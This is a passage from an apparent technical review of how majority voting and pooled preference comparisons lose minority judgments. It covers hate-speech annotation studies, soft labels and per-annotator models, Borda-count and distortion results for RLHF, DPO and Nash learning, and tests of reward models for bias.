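| Accuracy where they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
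| Accuracy on the hate/offensive boundary | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on the boundary | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

On 405 of the disputed posts (42.6%), the boundary cases, every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive" and nobody chose "normal". If annotators had picked labels at random, about a quarter of disputed posts would look like this, or a third if posts with three different labels are excluded. Disagreement is therefore concentrated in the boundary cases, but the other 57.4% of disputed posts each had at least one vote for "normal". The difference matters for a filter that removes both hateful and offensive posts, because it would remove the boundary cases whichever label won the vote, while at least one annotator saw nothing to remove in each of the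 others.

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the annotators drew the line between offence and hatred in different places, rather than simply misreading the posts. They could check this in HateXplain because its annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. The team measured the overlap between two annotators as the number of words both had highlighted divided by the number either had highlighted. On boundary posts, the average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference that could easily be chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

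This is good evidence that the annotators weren't reading carelessly, although two people may both highlight an obvious slur even if one has misunderstood the sentence around it. It doesn't show whether they disagreed because their values differ or because the definition of "hate speech" was unclear. The team also acknowledges that it can't tell cultural differences from personal ones, because it had three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds.

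The paper's main conclusion is that no change to training recovers the judgments lost in voting, so developers must change how they collect judgments. The experiment doesn't establish this, because its accuracy figures treat the majority label as correct. A model that predicted the outvoted annotator perfectly would be scored wrong on every disputed post. A rough alternative is to score each prediction by how many of the three annotators agree with it. If every disputed post split two to one, the three models' predictions matched nearly the same share of the votes on those posts: 48% for the majority-label model, 49% for the soft-label model and 47% for the per-annotator model, out of a possible 67%.

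Having only three annotators also limits how high any model could score. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a post offensive and 40% would call it hate speech. When a panel of three splits two to one on this post, the majority chooses "offensive" 60% of the time. A model that always predicted the population's majority label would therefore score 60% on such posts. Nobody knows how evenly the population divides on the HateXplain posts, but part of the drop from 80% to 58% comes from selecting posts where one different vote could have changed the label.

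Averaging the 106 per-annotator heads combines everyone's judgments again at the last step, so a head may have learned its annotator's minority view and had no effect on the answer. Muhumuza and colleagues admit this, though they wrongly attribute the averaging to Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, who took a majority vote among the heads. They report no comparison of each head's predictions with its own annotator's labels, which would show whether minority judgments survived.

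The paper's finding about confidence is better supported. On boundary posts, which had divided the annotators, the majority-label model gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.710, compared with 0.495 for the per-annotator model. Averaging heads that disagree lowers confidence almost automatically, and the paper reports confidence only for errors, so it doesn't show whether the per-annotator model was also less confident when it was right. But a moderator who sends low-confidence cases to human review would have caught more of these errors with the per-annotator model.

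The team recommends a graded scale of harm and human review of disputed posts. It also recommends recruiting annotators from the communities the posts target and giving them proper pay, warnings and mental-health support. A graded scale would record more than a choice between "hate" and "offensive", but it may not increase agreement between annotators. The three psychiatrists in the previous section used a five-point scale and agreed poorly.

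### Scoring a classifier against people

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measures the share of individual judgments, rather than majority labels, that a classifier agrees with, after removing slips, which are answers the annotators wouldn't normally give. Its main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contains 1.8 million online comments, each rated as toxic or not by four to ten people. Some annotators rated the same comment twice. On close votes, where 55–60% agreed, they changed their answer 29.1% of the time. Two answers differ when exactly one is a slip, so the slip rate $s$ satisfies $2s(1-s) = 0.291$, which gives $s = 0.176$.

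The team used such rates to estimate each comment's distribution of settled judgments, then tested an imaginary classifier that reproduces every majority label. Its AUROC was 1.0 against the majority labels but 0.734 against the settled judgments. It identified only 49.4% of settled "toxic" judgments, because the rest concerned comments that the majority had passed. A real classifier's AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.726, almost the same as the imaginary one's, so predicting majority labels more accurately would have improved it little. This limit applies to classifiers that output only yes or no. A model that predicted the share of people who object to each comment could rank the comments better.

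### What separate heads and descriptions of annotators add

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested a model with shared layers and a separate head for each annotator on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three annotators per post and an average of 4,807 posts per annotator. The model predicted the majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels. Using eighteen separate models, one per annotator, gave an F1 of only 53.5, probably because each was trained on too little data, and training took seven times as long as for the model with shared layers.

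The gain in F1 came from fewer false alarms. The share of flags that matched the majority label rose from 50% to 59%, but the share of majority-labelled hate speech that the model flagged fell from 69% to 60%. That fall matters to a developer who adopts separate heads to protect people who object.

The variance among the heads' predictions also tracked disagreement among the annotators better than two standard measures of model uncertainty did. It averaged 0.170 when the majority prediction was wrong and 0.049 when it was right. But a single model trained to predict disagreement did about as well, so developers don't need separate heads just to find contested posts.

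A multi-head model needs many labels from each annotator. On GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit posts with 82 annotators, it beat majority training on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had never marked a particular emotion in the training data, so their heads had no examples of it. With only the 53 annotators who had more than 1,000 labels, the multi-head model did better on four of the six, though the ranges still overlapped. A shortage of labels may also help explain the HateXplain result, where a head could have as few as 50 posts.

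In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) used a dataset in which each person had rated only about 20 texts, too few to train a separate output head for each person. They gave one model the text along with the annotator's demographics and answers to a short survey about online life, and it predicted how offensive that person would find the text on a five-point scale. The average error for individuals fell 22%, from 0.88 to 0.69, and the error in predicting the variance among annotators fell 33%. Adding annotator ID numbers to the input made the predictions worse.

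A second model predicted which group a text targeted, so that the system could estimate what members of that group would think. The soft label of 0.2 in the running example lacks this information. The error in predicting the average rating by members of the targeted group also fell by 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59. But the second model identified exactly the right groups for only 58 of the 100 texts that the team checked by hand. Predictions for transgender annotators were among the worst, with an average error above 1.24. Fleisig and colleagues warn against using such predictions instead of asking the people concerned, since members of a group also disagree with one another.

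### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly find that keeping the votes captures disagreement better, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft and majority labels on photographs, politeness ratings and questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With soft labels, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence questions and hardly changed on the other two tasks. The distance between predicted and actual distributions fell on all three. The paper gives the average reduction as 32%, but its results show 32% for photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for sentences.

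Some of the benefit of soft labels could come from correcting bad labels rather than from recording disagreement. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the two effects by collecting new annotations. On its more ambiguous dataset, accuracy was 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points higher with soft labels than with corrected majority labels.

Keeping minority judgments does not seem to require elaborate methods. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (2025) found that soft labels, or treating each vote as a separate training example, often did best across a range of measures. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues, however, that such measures test whether a model reproduces the spread of human opinion, not whether it makes good decisions. Keeping the votes also does not guarantee fairer treatment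 of different groups. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, found that it helped in some configurations.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains from a compromise between one head per person and one label for everybody. They grouped annotators by how often each pair agreed, usually into three groups, and gave each group its own head. In datasets with exactly three annotators, each annotator was a separate group. Across hate-speech datasets in 13 languages, the average macro-F1, which gives every label equal weight, rose from 61.2 with training on majority labels to 73.9 with group heads.

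Weak baselines account for part of that gap. The majority-trained model scored 47.4 in English, about what a classifier would get by never flagging anything, and 21.0 in isiZulu. Without those two languages, the averages are 66.1 and 72.5. The team scored every method against majority labels, so the remaining gain shows that the groups' heads predict the majority better, but it doesn't show how well they represent outvoted annotators.

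In the 2025 edition of Learning With Disagreements, a public competition, teams could be scored on predicting the soft label of each text, the answer of each annotator, or both (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). The three best teams overall predicted individual answers first, then added them up to get soft labels. This is a reason to keep separate votes even when a developer only wants the total.

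Individual annotators' answers were still hard to predict when there were many annotators. On 18,778 exchanges that 506 annotators had judged for irony, only the winning team did significantly better than a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer. Its error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for the baseline. The team showed a language model examples of each annotator's past answers, and found that adding demographic details barely improved the predictions. On a paraphrasing task, where the same four people had judged all 500 items and explained their answers, the best team cut the average error from 36% of the scale to 8%. The competition included no hate speech that year, and every annotator in the test data had also appeared in training, so the results don't show how well these methods would predict a new annotator's objections.

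### When voting is the right choice

The same calculation that shows how voting removes minority judgments also supports voting when those judgments are mistakes. If the 20% of annotators who call a text unacceptable have clicked the wrong button, taking the majority of five labels cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. A soft label would preserve the mistakes and make a harmless text look mildly controversial. Voting reduces errors in this way if most annotators are right and their mistakes are independent. As *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes, the choice of voting rule depends on assumptions about the noise in people's answers.

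Gordon and colleagues' results give some idea of where the assumption holds. When annotators chose which meaning of a word a sentence used, the majority label matched 98.7% of individual answers, and 99.7% after the team removed estimated slips, so voting loses almost nothing. For ratings of adult content on web pages, the figures were 79.1% and 79.5%, so nearly all the disagreement was settled opinion and voting would discard real judgments. For the credibility of news articles, the match rose from 49.1% to 62.6%, which suggests a mixture, although the team had to use a rougher estimate of slips because no questions were repeated. A developer can find out which situation applies with little extra work by asking some annotators the same question twice.

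The need to reach a single decision is another argument for voting, but a developer can take the vote after the model has made its predictions. Gordon and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which must decide whether a video can earn advertising money, however well a model predicts the spread of opinion. If everyone's view counts equally and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, following the majority disappoints the fewest people. But the majority can always be calculated later from the individual votes, which can't be recovered once only the majority is kept. There is therefore little reason to combine votes before training except to save storage and effort or to remove careless errors.

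Keeping individual judgments instead of taking a majority vote before training matters most when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose a developer considers showing a joke to someone it offends five times as bad as withholding it from someone who would have accepted it. If 20% of people object, the expected harm is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for showing the joke and 0.8 for blocking it, so the developer should block it. A model trained on three-person majority votes estimates that 10.4% object. With that estimate, the expected harm is 0.52 for showing the joke and 0.90 for blocking it, so the developer shows it.

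## How a reward model turns conflicting preferences into one score

Developers can keep annotators' votes separate when they train a classifier, but for a reward model they usually pool comparisons from many people, without giving the model any information about who made which choice. They then fit one score to each reply, which implicitly combines people's preferences by a definite rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies this rule.

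The term hidden context refers to anything that affects a judgment but that the model being trained never receives. Examples include the annotator's identity, mood and careless mistakes, as well as the instruction the annotator followed, if some people chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. In the running example, the reward model receives the question about the religious practice and the replies to it, but not the fact that sixteen of the twenty people who objected to the joke belong to that religion.

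### The Borda count theorem

The Borda count of an output is its average chance of being preferred to another output. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$, and $m$ is the number of outputs, then

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

where an output counts as winning half the time against itself. The name comes from an election rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues is that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks outputs in exactly the order of their Borda counts. It assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any output any score. Real reward models have limited data and must score texts they have never seen, so they follow the rule only approximately.

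The proof starts from what training does to a single score. If an output wins more comparisons than the model predicts, training raises its score, and if it wins fewer, training lowers it. Training stops when the predicted and actual totals match for every output:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

Suppose $a$ gets a higher score than $b$. The model predicts that $a$ does better than $b$ against every third output, and that $a$ wins more than half of its comparisons with $b$, so the predicted total for $a$ is higher. Because predicted totals equal actual totals, $a$ also has the higher Borda count. The full proof adds a penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.

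This rule is harmless in some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks outputs by average utility, or how much people value each one on average, if individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. Random carelessness might meet these conditions. Disagreement about the joke doesn't, because people disagree much more about the joke than about a plain explanation of the practice.

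### How the strength of an objection disappears

Suppose that 80 of the 100 annotators find the reply with the joke (A) a little livelier than a plain explanation (B) and prefer it by 1 unit of utility. The other 20 find the joke offensive and prefer B by 10 units. If everyone consistently chooses the reply they prefer, A wins 80% of the comparisons. The fitted gap between the scores must satisfy $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.8$, so

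$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

in favour of the joke. The average difference in utility is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, which favours the plain explanation. A chatbot trained on these scores learns to tell the joke.

The fitted gap would be 1.39 whether the 20 preferred B by a tenth of a unit or by a thousand. B has the higher average if they prefer it by more than 4 units, but the comparisons don't show whether they do. A better fitting method can't solve this. In one population, half the people could prefer B by 3 units and half A by 1, while in another, half could prefer B by 1 and half A by 3. Both populations split 50–50, but the average favours B in the first and A in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons.

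Real people are less consistent, and their inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are. If each annotator chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry formula, someone with a preference of 1 unit picks their favourite 73% of the time, while someone with a preference of 10 units almost always does. A then wins 58% of comparisons, and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.34. But the probability of picking the favourite soon levels off as preferences get stronger, so the gap would be almost the same, 0.35, if the 20 preferred B by only 5 units.

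If annotators choose consistently, each one adds to an output's Borda count only the share of outputs they rank below it. An annotator who would close the app over the joke therefore has the same effect as one who mildly dislikes it, if both rank it last. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it.

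Whether the strength of a preference should count is a separate question. The calculation above assumes that ten units mean the same for everyone, and there is no agreed way to check that. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Someone who believes that each person should count equally, however strongly they feel, may accept the result for A and B. But that argument supports a vote that people chose deliberately, and the Borda count has another property that few people would choose.

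### How a third reply can change the winner

In a third reply, C, the chatbot refuses to discuss religion. Everyone prefers the plain explanation to the refusal. The 80 prefer the joke to the refusal, while the 20 prefer the refusal to the joke. The joke therefore wins 80% of its comparisons with each of the other replies. The plain explanation wins 20% against the joke and 100% against the refusal. If all three pairs are equally common, the joke has the highest average win rate, at 80% compared with 60% for the plain explanation.

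Suppose instead that the chatbot often refuses, so that 70% of the replies drawn for comparison are refusals, and the joke and the plain explanation make up 15% each. The joke still wins 80% of its comparisons. The plain explanation is now compared with a refusal about 82% of the time, so it wins 86% of its comparisons and gets the higher score, even though nobody's opinion has changed. It scores higher than the joke once refusals exceed 60% of the replies drawn.

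Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that the same dependence affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one of their examples, raising a third response's share of the draws from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated how much political groups valued the answers to 1,519 questions from US opinion surveys, then calculated the Borda ranking for different mixtures of answers. Changing the mixture could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. These results were calculated from estimated preferences rather than observed in trained models, but they suggest that the problem can arise with ordinary opinions.

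The Borda count can also favour replies that nobody likes much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium length. Medium-length summaries have the lowest average utility but win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so they get the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason chatbots sound like "the safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training.

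Annotators can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. In the example with many refusals, the 80 who like the joke could claim to prefer a refusal to the plain explanation. The plain explanation would then win only 20% of its comparisons, and the joke would come first again.

### Predicting a spread of scores

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each reply. One version predicts the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of a bell curve. The chance that A beats B is then

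$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread pulls every prediction towards 50%. If a reply sometimes loses to very poor replies and sometimes beats excellent ones, training gives it a wide spread. Another version predicts a probability for each of ten fixed scores. In both versions the spread represents disagreement, so it would remain even with unlimited data.

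The team tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset, HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They measured $r^2$, the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between replies rather than from the spread of scores for each reply. A lower value indicates more hidden context. With the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 on harmlessness comparisons alone and 0.53 on the mixture. With the ten-score version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the conflict without information about which instruction the annotators had followed.

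The team had made this conflict unusually strong. In the original data, a model could predict the instruction from the user's message, because most messages in the harmlessness part tried to provoke harmful replies. To prevent this, the team had GPT-3.5, a language model, relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. The results therefore show that the method can detect a large planted conflict, but they don't show whether it would detect a small religious minority. A single $r^2$ is also hard to interpret, since 0.53 was the value for mixed data in one version and for harmlessness data alone in the other.

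A developer can use the spread by ranking replies by the low end of their predicted scores. The joke would then tend to lose to the plain explanation, which offends nobody. But information about the Pell Grant also divides annotators, so a wide spread could count against it too. The spread also doesn't show how strongly annotators object. If the data contain only comparisons between A and B, the 80–20 split determines only the ratio of the gap in means to the combined spread, which is 0.84 however strongly the 20 object to the joke.

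### Distortion, a measure of lost utility

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility such training can lose. They assume that every user assigns each reply a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry formula. A parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. The distortion of a training method is

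$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method achieves}}$$

for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of what was possible.

If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

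Gölz and colleagues give an example in which people comparing their best and worst options choose the worst 1% of the time. Then $\beta$ is about 4.6 and this bound is about 2.34.

This again happens because choices understate strong preferences. Suppose that $\beta = 4.6$ and that about 19% of users get utility 1 from one special reply and nothing from any other. The remaining 81% get nothing from the special reply and 0.1 from each of the others. When the special reply is compared with another, the first group chooses it 99% of the time, and the second group chooses the other reply 61% of the time. Overall, every comparison splits 50–50. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish the special reply from the others, even though its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08, a ratio of 2.3.

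The main training methods differ in how close they come to the bound. Developers normally limit how far training moves the chatbot from the original model, and this limit matters a great deal.

| Method | Distortion if training may choose any reply | Distortion if the chatbot must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β and at most about β²/4, for large β | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if developers draw the two replies in a pair together |
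| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 for large β, the best possible | The same |

Nash learning searches for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat in pairwise comparisons, averaged over users, instead of fitting a score to each reply. With $\beta = 4.6$ it meets the bound of 2.34, while the proven upper bound for unrestricted RLHF is about 5.5.

The exponential result for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the replies people compared and those the chatbot can produce. Suppose annotators compared A and B almost only with a popular reply C, which the original model hardly ever writes. The scores of A and B then depend mostly on how often each is preferred to C. A tiny minority that loves B can lift B's score above A's, even though A has much higher average utility. Training can't change the model enough to make C common, so it favors B. Gölz and colleagues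 leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared replies come from the original model, so the exponential bound may not apply to ordinary training.

A better worst-case guarantee doesn't necessarily help the people who object to the joke. If, on the 0-to-1 scale, the 80 get 0.1 from the joke, the 20 get 1 from the plain explanation, and each group gets 0 from the other reply, the joke averages 0.08 and the explanation 0.20. Nash learning still chooses the joke because it wins 58% of the comparisons. The distortion is 2.5, which is within the guarantee of about 5 for preferences this strong. As *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out, distortion measures the loss for the population as a whole, not for particular people or groups.

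*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal bound to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method requires each user's group memberships and gives different users different replies. In a test that simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. A chatbot with access to users' religions could in principle answer members of a religion and other users differently, but the method doesn't help a company that needs one rule for everybody.

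### When direct training on a mixed population can succeed

Shirali and colleagues ask what a developer would need to know about annotators to train one chatbot for the average user. They divide the population into types whose members value replies similarly, and aim for the average reward across types. They justify this target by noting that comparisons don't determine some features of each type's rewards, such as the zero point. Under mild conditions, only a weighted average ranks replies the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. If the target is instead to maximize the satisfaction of the worst-off type, the ranking can depend on which of those sets is used. They accept that the choice of target is ultimately a social question, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

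Learning the average preference from anonymous comparisons is impossible. But if the developer records which pairs of comparisons came from the same person, they can estimate how much preferences vary between people and use this to correct part of the error in DPO. Grouping anonymous annotators after the fact is harder. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), two-way choices cannot identify the hidden types of annotator, so annotators would have to rank at least three replies at a time.

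Direct training can recover the average exactly if every type judges every pair and each follows the Bradley-Terry formula. The method keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. With two types whose preferences for A over B are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the odds that both choose A instead of both choosing B are

$$\frac{\sigma(d_1)\,\sigma(d_2)}{\sigma(-d_1)\,\sigma(-d_2)} = e^{d_1+d_2}$$

The logarithm of these odds, divided by the number of types, is the average preference.

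In the joke example, this method recovers the correct average preference but discards almost all the judgments. Five equally common types represent the annotators. Four prefer the joke by 1 unit, and one prefers the plain explanation by 10. Among unanimous judgments, the log-odds in favor of the joke are 4 − 10 = −6, and dividing by five gives the correct average, −1.2. But all five types agree only about once in 190 attempts, nearly always because the four happen to choose the plain explanation. If everyone always chose the option they preferred, the five types would never agree and the method would have no data to use.

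Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of direct methods. With more than three types, a training loss in that class reliably leads to the right answer only if it excludes every disputed pair. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the data but requires more resources.

In an experiment with three simulated types who preferred replies of different lengths, the unanimous method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. For a chatbot trained directly, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulation generated new judgments for each pair until all three types agreed, so the comparison leaves out the method's main drawback, which is that real annotators would have to judge the same pair over and over.

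### Do pooled comparisons satisfy reasonable voting criteria?

Despite these criticisms, RLHF can satisfy two criteria that people expect of a fair election. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method returns that ranking. Condorcet consistency requires the method to rank a reply first if it beats every other reply head to head. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF meets both criteria if only one evaluator labels each comparison, which is the way many developers collect data.

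The Borda count can violate both criteria. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each other colour by three votes to two, but red has the higher Borda count, by 7 points to 6.

If each pair has only one label, the conflict disappears. An output's Borda count then depends only on how many rivals it beat, so an output that beat all of them comes first. But the "majority" on each pair is now one person. If that person is drawn at random from the hundred, the label has an 80% chance of going to the joke and a 20% chance of going to the plain explanation. The result therefore shows that fitting a score doesn't have to distort the labels, but the labels themselves may not represent the population. The score also gives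 no weight to how strongly anyone objects, and even a method that always followed the true majority would choose the joke.

Which reply scores highest also depends on the kind of reward model. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies models that score replies with a weighted sum of fixed features, like the small scorers on embeddings described earlier. It finds that they can violate pairwise majority consistency even when every pair has the same number of comparisons. Such a model can even rank a reply above one that every annotator prefers to it, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). If no reply beats all the others, Condorcet's criterion doesn't pick a winner, and the majority's preferences must contain a cycle, according to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025).

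### Whose views real reward models hold

The theorems describe ideal fits. A basic check on real reward models is whether their scores follow the division of opinion at all. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, took 150 pairs of replies from six datasets and asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each reply. They compared the average estimate with the prediction of one widely downloaded reward model. The correlation was 0.80 for the 44 prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for the 106 with several acceptable answers. On datasets the model hadn't trained on, the correlation for prompts with several acceptable answers fell to 0.25, though that figure comes from 34 pairs.

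The weak correlation is a different failure from the loss of strength, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to many people's choices between two replies can reproduce an 80–20 split exactly. It suggests too few judgments per pair or poor generalization to new texts. The study is small, and its three annotators were guessing at other people's preferences. When the team retrained the model to give replies closer scores where another language model's repeated judgments disagreed, the correlation for prompts with several acceptable answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

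*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) examined whose opinions seven open reward models favour. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions from US opinion surveys. Yang converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched people's answers overall depended mainly on the model, but ranking the groups by how well they matched gave similar results across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The scores were closest to the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from those of some religious groups and people with strong political views.

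Part of this pattern may come from the conversion into percentages. If a model's scores lie close together, the percentages are nearly equal and will resemble the answers of whichever groups are most divided. Groups with strong shared convictions will look badly represented even if the model doesn't score their preferred answers lower than others. Similar rankings across models don't show that pooling comparisons caused the pattern, since the underlying language models may share it. Yang tried to steer the models by describing the intended group in the prompt, but this had very little effect. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, so the results may not hold for newer reward models.

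More recently, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models, of which 16 are dedicated reward models and the rest mostly chatbots trained with DPO. In one part, each model chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a sentence. Skywork-8B, a highly ranked reward model, chose the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, a nearly neutral figure that averages opposite preferences across topics. It chose the stereotype in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% of pairs about professions, but the anti-stereotype in 57% of pairs about race and 60% of pairs about religion. The religion figure is uncertain because there were only 78 such pairs. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite.

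These opposite tendencies were not visible in a single average, and other tests for the same bias didn't always detect them. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations, yet it chose the gender stereotype in 67% of the continuation pairs. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text changed one model's overall preference from anti-stereotypes to stereotypes.

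Standard rankings of reward models are a poor guide to these problems. Across the 24 models with published scores on RewardBench, the usual benchmark, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found a correlation of 0.80 between the benchmark score and accuracy on questions about safety, morality and ethics that have an agreed answer. The benchmark score's correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, which could be due to chance.

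## What an embedding keeps and what it discards

The Borda count theorem in the previous section assumes a model that can give any output any score. A real reward model computes the score from an embedding, so two replies with the same embedding get the same score. Suppose a mocking joke and an affectionate joke about a religious practice share an embedding. The mocking joke wins 40% of its comparisons with a plain explanation, and the affectionate joke wins 80%. If the two jokes are equally common, the reward model's best prediction is 60% for both.

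Different texts rarely have exactly the same full-sized embedding. According to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), a language model gives different texts different internal states. But two embeddings can be so close that a simple scorer, trained on limited data, gives them almost the same score. Shortening the embeddings can make them identical, which makes the effect easier to study.

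### Embedding loss and agreement cost

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart split a reward model's error into two parts. They measure the error as excess loss, which is the cross-entropy loss beyond that of a model that knows every true win rate. For a comparison with true win rate $p$ and predicted win rate $q$, the excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

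$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is zero when the prediction is right and grows as the prediction gets further from the truth. It is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Predicting 60% gives 0.081 nats for the mocking joke and 0.092 for the affectionate one.

Let $p$ be the share of comparisons that reply $y$ wins against reply $y'$, pooled over all annotators. Let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average win rate over all pairs of replies that the embedding $\phi$ cannot tell apart from this pair (60% in the example). Then

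$$L(r) - L^* = \underbrace{E\big[D(p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{E\big[D(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y')))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

where $L(r)$ is the reward model's loss, $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss, and $E$ averages over prompts and pairs of replies.

The embedding loss comes from the distinctions that the embedding discards, so changing the scorer cannot reduce it. The agreement cost is the gap between the model's predictions and the win rates that the embedding preserves. It can stay above zero even with the best possible scores, because people's pooled preferences may not fit any single score.

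Despite its name, the agreement cost can include errors from a poorly fitted scorer as well as conflict among people. If the embedding separates every reply, the embedding loss is zero and the entire excess loss counts as agreement cost, even the part caused by a scorer that is too simple or by training that stopped too early.

### A cycle of three replies

The clearest case of preferences that no score can fit is a preference cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Each person can be perfectly consistent and the pooled preferences can still form a cycle. Suppose that three equally large groups of annotators rank three replies about the religious practice:

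| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rather have a joke or nothing than a lecture | Joke | Refusal | Explanation |
| Want chatbots to stay away from religion, and above all not to joke about it | Refusal | Explanation | Joke |
| Want an answer, preferably a serious one | Explanation | Joke | Refusal |

Dong, Yu and Poupart give an abstract example with three outputs, which could be a joke, a refusal and an explanation. The joke beats the refusal in two thirds of comparisons, the refusal beats the explanation in two thirds, and the explanation beats the joke in two thirds.

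To predict a win rate of 2/3, a Bradley-Terry model needs a gap of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ between the scores. The joke would have to score 0.69 above the refusal, the refusal 0.69 above the explanation, and the explanation 0.69 above the joke. The joke would then have to score 2.08 above itself. The best available compromise gives all three replies the same score and predicts 50% everywhere, which costs

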